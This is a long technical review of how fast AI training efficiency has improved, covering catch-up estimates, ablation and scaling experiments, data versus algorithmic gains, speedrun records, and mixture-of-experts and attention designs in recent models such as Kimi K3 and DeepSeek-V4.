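A critic objected that Scher's result depended on a few inefficient models, chiefly xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Many people in the field believe that the developers of these models used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A trend line that starts at such a model falls steeply, because a developer with ordinary methods can soon match it with much less compute. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same band with far less compute by Epoch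 AI's estimate, although training methods had not become several times more efficient in that week.

When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. He also pointed to three thresholds whose lines contained neither model and still fell by 16-fold to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that removing two models had changed the average considerably. The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data.

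The critic also thought the figures were too high because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models reason for longer before they answer. The two still ended up close together, and both thought that 3-fold was too low for the rate at which developers match existing models. After allowing for other studies, Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

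DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. The date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so settling the forecasts would require scores on the old version. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model in November 2026, scores 65 on the new version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

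### Sources of error

Few models have both a good compute estimate and comparable scores, so a single unusual pair of models can dominate a trend. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year. Missing data can also distort the start of a trend line. In Scher's dataset, GPT-4 is the first model to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models that probably reached some of them earlier lack a compute estimate or a score. The trends for these low thresholds therefore start from one of the largest training runs of its time.

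The difficulty of separating compute from time affects regressions more. In the 2025 paper's formula, the yearly gain is e raised to the power of (yearly rise in b) / k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the gain is 12-fold when k is 0.12 and 4-fold when k is 0.22. Both values of k came from the same collection of benchmark scores.

Differences between developers make it even harder to separate the effects of software and scale. The 2024 formula represents software quality by date alone, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with weak methods compensate with bigger runs, those runs perform worse than their size would suggest, so the regression underestimates the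 benefit of scale and attributes too much of the improvement over time to software. If the developers with the best methods also have the biggest runs, the regression instead underestimates software progress.

Whitfill sees plausible arguments for both patterns, but he found a sign that the 2024 regression overstates progress. β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but about 0.04 in the regression. Since the rate of progress, h, is the yearly improvement divided by β, the regression may overstate it about ninefold. If the same correction held for parameters as well as data, the exponential growth rate would be divided by nine, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the yearly gain from 2.8-fold to about 12%.

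Whitfill also simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. A true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when the correlation between the quality of methods and dataset size was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5. These results depend on how much quality varies among developers, which Whitfill had to assume. He also calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

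The most extreme correction is hard to believe. If efficiency improved by only 12% a year, GPT-3 would have needed less than twice its training compute to match gpt-oss-20b, released five years later, and post-training seems unlikely to account for the rest of the difference. But a smaller correction could still cut the estimate substantially, and Anson Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating for his paper. The objection applies less to the 2025 method, because k comes from models that share a recipe, but this makes the estimate depend on twelve Llama models.

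Post-training adds an error that none of these methods can remove, because most datasets count only pre-training compute. Any improvement from a large programme of reinforcement learning therefore looks like a gain that required no compute. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models he used, though not for Grok 4. That assumption becomes less reliable as developers shift compute to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found only one published growth rate for post-training methods, an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

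### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher studies what he calls "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Forecasts of AGI depend more on frontier progress, which is how much the most capable models improve because of better software, with compute held fixed. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models that need less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating, for example, how well a model with 2020's methods and today's compute would perform, and nobody trains such models at full size.

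Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and often know something about how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Compute estimates usually omit the compute that went into the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer exceed the best existing teacher with the same amount of compute. A 60-fold yearly gain in catching up is therefore compatible with much slower progress at the frontier.

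The formula in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues implies, as a rough estimate, that software and compute have contributed about equally to progress at the frontier. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better software would have added about 0.3 units a year, though estimates from the three Llama families range from 0.1 to 0.5. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year.

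The lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shows how quickly developers catch up in practice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months on the ECI since January. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

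*How far behind are open models?* compares results across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. If so, catch-up rates calculated from public benchmarks are also too high.

A short lag also leaves little time for software progress. If training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of only 1.8 in three months and 2.2 in four. Even at 60-fold a year, it falls by a factor of less than 4 in four months. A developer only three or four months behind must therefore have a substantial fraction of the leader's training compute or learn from the leader's models. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit distillation for much of China's progress,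 though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. American developers have recently strengthened their defences against distillation, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

### Ho's estimate of tenfold a year

The best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, is from Anson Ho's review of this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. It is meant to cover all of training, including post-training, which is one reason it is higher than the 2024 paper's threefold. Ho considers the evidence poor and wouldn't defend any exact number. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods support it and it agrees with Amodei's guess and the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks,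 since many of the studies share compute estimates and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work up to September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the overall rate.

Ho's best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in training compute on Epoch AI's dashboard, this implies that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold across his interval. Ho finds the tenfold figure suspicious when he extends it over several years. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their architectures are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that help mainly in large training runs, so the 50-fold figure may count part of the gain twice.

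## Experiments on which changes produced the efficiency gains

Researchers can test Ho's suspicion about data and large training runs by training models that differ in only one respect, instead of comparing finished models from different developers. In an ablation, they take a model that works well, remove or replace one component, retrain the model and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. If the full model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP and the version without the component needs 1.5 × 10¹⁶, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5.

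A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at many sizes. On a chart with logarithmic axes, each version's loss (minus the part that scaling cannot remove) falls roughly along a straight line as compute grows. If the lines for two versions are parallel, the better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size. If they spread apart, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the amount of training compute.

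In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used both methods to investigate what produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated by regression in 2024.

### Small changes to the transformer

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, almost 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. For each change, the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They then measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

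| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after each block | ×1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | ×1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | ×1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | ×1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under ×1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters. Position encodings mark where each token is in the text. An activation function is a simple operation applied between the network's matrix multiplications.

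The combined gain was smaller than the separate gains predicted. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from the LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's advantage.

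The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. All four figures are below the predicted values, so multiplying published gains from separate papers will probably overstate progress.

### Why transformers gain more from scale

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps information about what it has read in a state, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, it multiplies the old state by learned factors between 0 and 1, which erase part of it, and adds information from the new token. It can use only this state to predict the next word, so a name from a thousand tokens earlier helps only if some trace of it has survived a thousand updates.

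For every earlier token, a transformer keeps a separate "key" and "value", both lists of numbers. It calculates a "query" for the current token, compares it with all the keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This operation, called attention, can retrieve the name in one step however far back it is. A transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to work through them in order. That makes transformers much faster to train on modern chips, but a comparison in FLOP leaves out this advantage.

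*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later ones. Larger transformers' predictions also improved more over the course of a passage than those of smaller transformers. This suggests that a transformer can use extra capacity to find patterns across long stretches of text, whereas an LSTM has to compress that text into its state.

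Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect on compute by training transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They fitted the results with the compute form of the scaling law:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute, C, raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39 and more than doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

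The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the transformer.

The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference from 0.093 as negligible, but over the six powers of ten between 10¹⁶ FLOP and a large 2023 training run, it would nearly double the gain from the four small changes.

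### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should use most additional compute to make the model larger. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

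Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, so their shorter runs stopped before the learning rate had fallen far enough, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, note that others have since confirmed the equal growth, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on data quality.

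Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model that took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. The standard scaling law, with the constants they fitted, shows why:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The size term (with N) and the data term (with D) are the parts of the loss that a developer can reduce.

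| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.30 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cheapest match for Gopher | 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.30 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from its shortage of data. By the formula, a 16-billion-parameter model could have matched it with about a quarter of the compute. This gain also depends on scale, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules lead to similar models at around 10²⁰ FLOP and increasingly different ones above that. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. They assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule until Hoffmann's replaced it, which is uncertain for many models.

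### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, or 2.1-fold a year, for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier of 2023. This is the product of three factors: 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 from switching to Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6 from everything else. The last factor includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure they took from other papers.

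Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The 3,360-fold gain is about 3.5 powers of ten, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of them, or 88%. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give.

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is 6.5 times larger than this total. They suggest that the remainder may come from data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation. The remainder could be larger, because 2.8-fold annual progress would compound to a gain of more than 80,000-fold over eleven years.

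Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the model chosen as a reference. Suppose a developer trains the same design of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with about four times more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against the ordinary transformer is zero. A researcher who uses an old baseline can therefore record rapid algorithmic progress for years after developers have stopped improving the algorithm.

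### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate from them across five orders of magnitude of compute. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

A small error in slope can change the total greatly over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The central estimate has also changed. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gives 6,930-fold, more than twice the total in the current paper. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed nearly the same, going from close to 90% to 88%.

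Better tuning might also improve how LSTMs scale, since few researchers have studied them at large sizes. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may hide much of the transformer's advantage on long texts. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, but other researchers have found that changes in architecture barely affect the scaling slope.

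The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with higher estimates. One puts the gain at 7-fold for a run of 10²² FLOP, the other at 20-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total to almost 12,000-fold and further increase the share that depends on scale. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that a few changes account for most of the gain at large scale than they are for any particular total.

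### Data as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of text and never varied the training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data are the main source of progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mostly to larger datasets aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mainly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated by other AI models. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI, which is around $1 billion each and apparently comes mostly from AI laboratories.

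Millidge concedes that he offers little detailed evidence, and he proposes an experiment that would train old and new architectures on old and new data with equal compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on all 49 combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

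Patel and Han's compute figures suggest that the two gains are not mostly independent, although they describe them that way because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Together, the newest recipe and dataset gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). The shortfall resembles the one in Gundlach's ablations, although noise and limited tuning may account for some of it.

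The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Training on the Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the 2019 collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. Coding benchmarks might have reversed that order.

Gains from filtering data may also shrink in large runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute, but it beat all five filtered versions once models had at least 330 million parameters and had made enough passes over the text. Large models also learned from documents with shuffled words, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

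Developers are still far from the point where they should stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a raw collection of 240 trillion tokens could start to beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, hundreds or thousands of times the compute estimated for GPT-6. The best filter may become less strict well before then. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that keeping only the best 3% of the data worked best in small runs, while lighter filters worked better in larger ones, when models saw each text only once. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came from tiny models and mostly from better selection of web text, so it is a poor guide to the largest runs.

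Synthetic data and distillation could have larger effects, but neither experiment measured them. Ho considers them the strongest part of Millidge's case. He gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is about a 33-fold reduction, excluding the compute used to train BERT. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data explain everything. He also wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains grow only as compute grows.

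The two accounts partly explain different measurements. Loss on ordinary web text measures how well a model predicts whatever people write, so training on exam questions does little to improve it. Benchmarks test particular skills, and developers can buy or generate data that teach those skills. The transformer can therefore account for most of the fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss, even if data account for most of the recent rise in benchmark scores.

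### Byrnes's breakdown and the NanoGPT speedruns

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to fit these findings together. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved efficiency by perhaps tenfold, or about 30% a year. He treats better data and methods that let models handle long texts separately. He does the same with changes such as reasoning training, which give models new abilities and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

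Another of Byrnes's categories is engineering that makes better use of particular chips. The gains from this work are limited and easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for each other. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60%, they make training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outside observer who assumed 60% utilisation for the new chips has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold annual estimate includes such gains.

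Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, revised the essay after readers objected. His first version estimated the gain beyond the transformer and Chinchilla scaling at only 3-fold to 5-fold. Readers also persuaded him to treat long-text methods separately, and one argued that DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts improved efficiency by more than a factor of 2. Others replied that Amodei might have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years, but this did not convince Byrnes.

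To check his breakdown, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. He chose these factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they illustrate his account but don't test it.

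Public competitions provide better records. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach uses AI models to estimate the FLOP of each record and sort the innovations by type. Changes to the architecture contributed most. Almost all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, while faster software and better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster.

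Gundlach treats the speedrun's starting point as equivalent to GPT-2 in 2019. On that assumption, training became about 30 times as efficient by 2026, or 1.61-fold a year, with the data held fixed. His earlier study implies a similar rate, 1.58-fold a year, for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He admits that the agreement is suspicious, since the earlier study includes the switch to transformers and the speedrun doesn't. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the earlier study only 2.9-fold.

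Including changes in training data raises the speedrun total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The additional factor of ten comes from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, which matched the original's score on one benchmark with far fewer tokens. But Gundlach thinks GPT-2's developers also wasted compute by repeating a small dataset many times. He estimates that better text alone, with the amount of text held fixed, produced only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain.

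| Source | Period | Algorithms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | ×3.7 | ×12.0 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, nanochat | 2019–2026 | ×5 | ×8 |
| Gundlach, speedruns | 2019–2026 | ×30 | ×10, including how developers used the data |

All three start from GPT-2, yet their figures for algorithms differ eightfold. Patel and Han used published recipes with limited tuning, whereas speedrun contestants spent two years optimising for one model size and one target loss. Some of the contestants' tricks probably work only at that size and loss. Gains in the speedrun looked similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. The competition's founder has warned that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale.

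## Tests of architectures that modify or replace the transformer

The transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The leading open-weight models still build on it, but their developers have replaced many of its parts, mostly to make the models more efficient.

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter on every token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to run. Attention adds further compute because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work of these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The model also stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, and this memory, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), a set of notes on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2, reports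 that doubling the number of attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel) would raise inference FLOP by 83% at 128,000 tokens.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. A developer can therefore increase total parameters by adding experts, while barely increasing the FLOP used.

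To measure the benefit of mixture-of-experts models, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. In their final test, they trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion for each token. It did slightly better than the dense model with about a seventh of the training compute. It also needs about a seventh of the FLOP at inference, but almost three times the memory for its parameters.

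Tian and colleagues also found that the advantage grows with training compute, but this growth may level off. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents, so the gain would approach a fixed factor.

Mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense models in very small runs. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. With 10 or 20 million active parameters, mixtures beat dense models only when the researchers gave them 5 to 20 times more data. With 50 million or more, even badly configured mixtures often beat dense models, and adding experts kept helping up to the largest ratio tested, 128 times as many expert parameters as each token used. Splitting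 a feed-forward network into pieces and running all of them made it worse, so the benefit comes from the extra parameters, not the splitting.

Those extra parameters become a weakness when developers run short of text and repeat it. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how often each text recurred. Small dense models tolerated about 8 repetitions, while mixtures began to get worse at 4 and fell behind dense models at 32. This is probably because the router settles early in training which expert handles which tokens, and each expert then memorises its small share. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, kept mixtures ahead of dense models even beyond 64 repetitions, though no remedy fully matched fresh data. The largest models tested had 8.5 billion total parameters.

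### The FLOP per token of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 contain 896 experts each. In each of these layers, a router selects 16 of the experts for each token, and two further "shared" experts process every token.

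The dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) imply that the selectable experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters, and each of the 92 layers has 896 experts.

| Part of Kimi K3 | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 2,720 billion | 49 billion |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 12 billion |
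| Routers and projections around the experts | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Attention and everything else (remainder) | about 38 billion | about 38 billion |
| Whole model | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

At 2 FLOP per active parameter, K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A dense model of the same size would need 5.6 × 10¹², or 27 times as much. K3's predecessor, K2, had 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so K3 needs about three times as much compute per token. Activating only some of the parameters does not reduce storage. Even at 4 bits per parameter, K3 fills about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips.

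For long texts, attention can take more computation than multiplying by the model's parameters. According to SemiAnalysis, K3 uses full attention in 24 layers, each with 96 heads that work on lists of 128 numbers. Comparing a query with one key takes about 2 × 128 FLOP, and adding the matching value takes the same number. Across all heads and layers, that is about 1.2 million FLOP for every earlier token. Attention therefore takes as much computation as the parameter multiplications at about 176,000 tokens, and six times as much at K3's limit of roughly a million. Some ways of arranging the calculation need more FLOP than this.

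### Compressed and sparse attention

Developers have several ways to shrink the KV cache. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Sliding-window attention keeps only the most recent tokens. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much memory one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model would need for a text of about 32,000 tokens.

| Type of layer | Memory per layer |
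|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | 1.05 MiB |

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs every head's key and value from it. K3's list has 512 numbers, while separate keys and values for its 96 heads would take 24,576. At 16 bits per number, this shrinks the 24 full-attention layers' cache for a million tokens from about 1.2 terabytes to 26 gigabytes. In DeepSeek's own test, on models with about 250 billion total parameters, latent attention stored 4% as much per token as ordinary attention and scored slightly higher on all four benchmarks. Latent attention saves memory and the time a chip spends reading it, but the model still compares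 each token with all the others.

Sparse attention also reduces the number of comparisons. In DeepSeek's version, a small network called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token at low precision, and the main attention operation reads only the best matches. Moonshot AI adopted the method in K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it replaces full attention in all 24 layers and reads at most 2,048 positions per query. At that limit, attention requires about 1% as much computation as the parameters, not counting the indexer, whose work still grows with the length of the text.

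*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that merges neighbouring tokens' entries in the cache. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then select among the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since these usually matter most for the next word. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller model in the series, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select up to 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At that ratio, a million tokens become about 8,000 entries.

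The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. For a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% as much FLOP per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, although it has more active parameters. V4-Pro also beats V3.2 on benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the compression is harmless, because DeepSeek changed the optimiser, the training data and the connections between layers at the same time.

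DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a better test of quality. In 2025, DeepSeek took an existing model with 671 billion parameters, switched it to sparse attention through further training, and matched the rest of the training to the earlier version as closely as it could. Scores stayed about the same overall, with small gains on some benchmarks and small losses on others. Since the model had learned most of its abilities with full attention, the test provides little evidence about training a model of that size with sparse attention from the start.

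### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention discards the list of earlier tokens altogether. Each head keeps a state of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but the state is a matrix that links keys to values. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, update the state S at every token and then read from it:

S_new = α S_old (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

output = S_new q

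Here k, v and q are the token's key, value and query, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are learned factors between 0 and 1. Multiplying by α makes old content fade. The bracket weakens whatever the state held under the key k, and the last term writes the new value there. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, uses a separate fading rate for each channel of the key. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is. Unlike an LSTM, these layers can process a training text in parallel, because the update is linear in the state. State-space models such as Mamba work in a similar way.

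A fixed-size state can't hold everything in a long text. In its 2026 survey of related work, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* notes that the main attention-free designs stayed below 15 billion parameters and had limited or barely tested long-context ability. Larger models are hybrids that keep full attention in a minority of layers. K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, close to Olmo Hybrid's three-to-one ratio.

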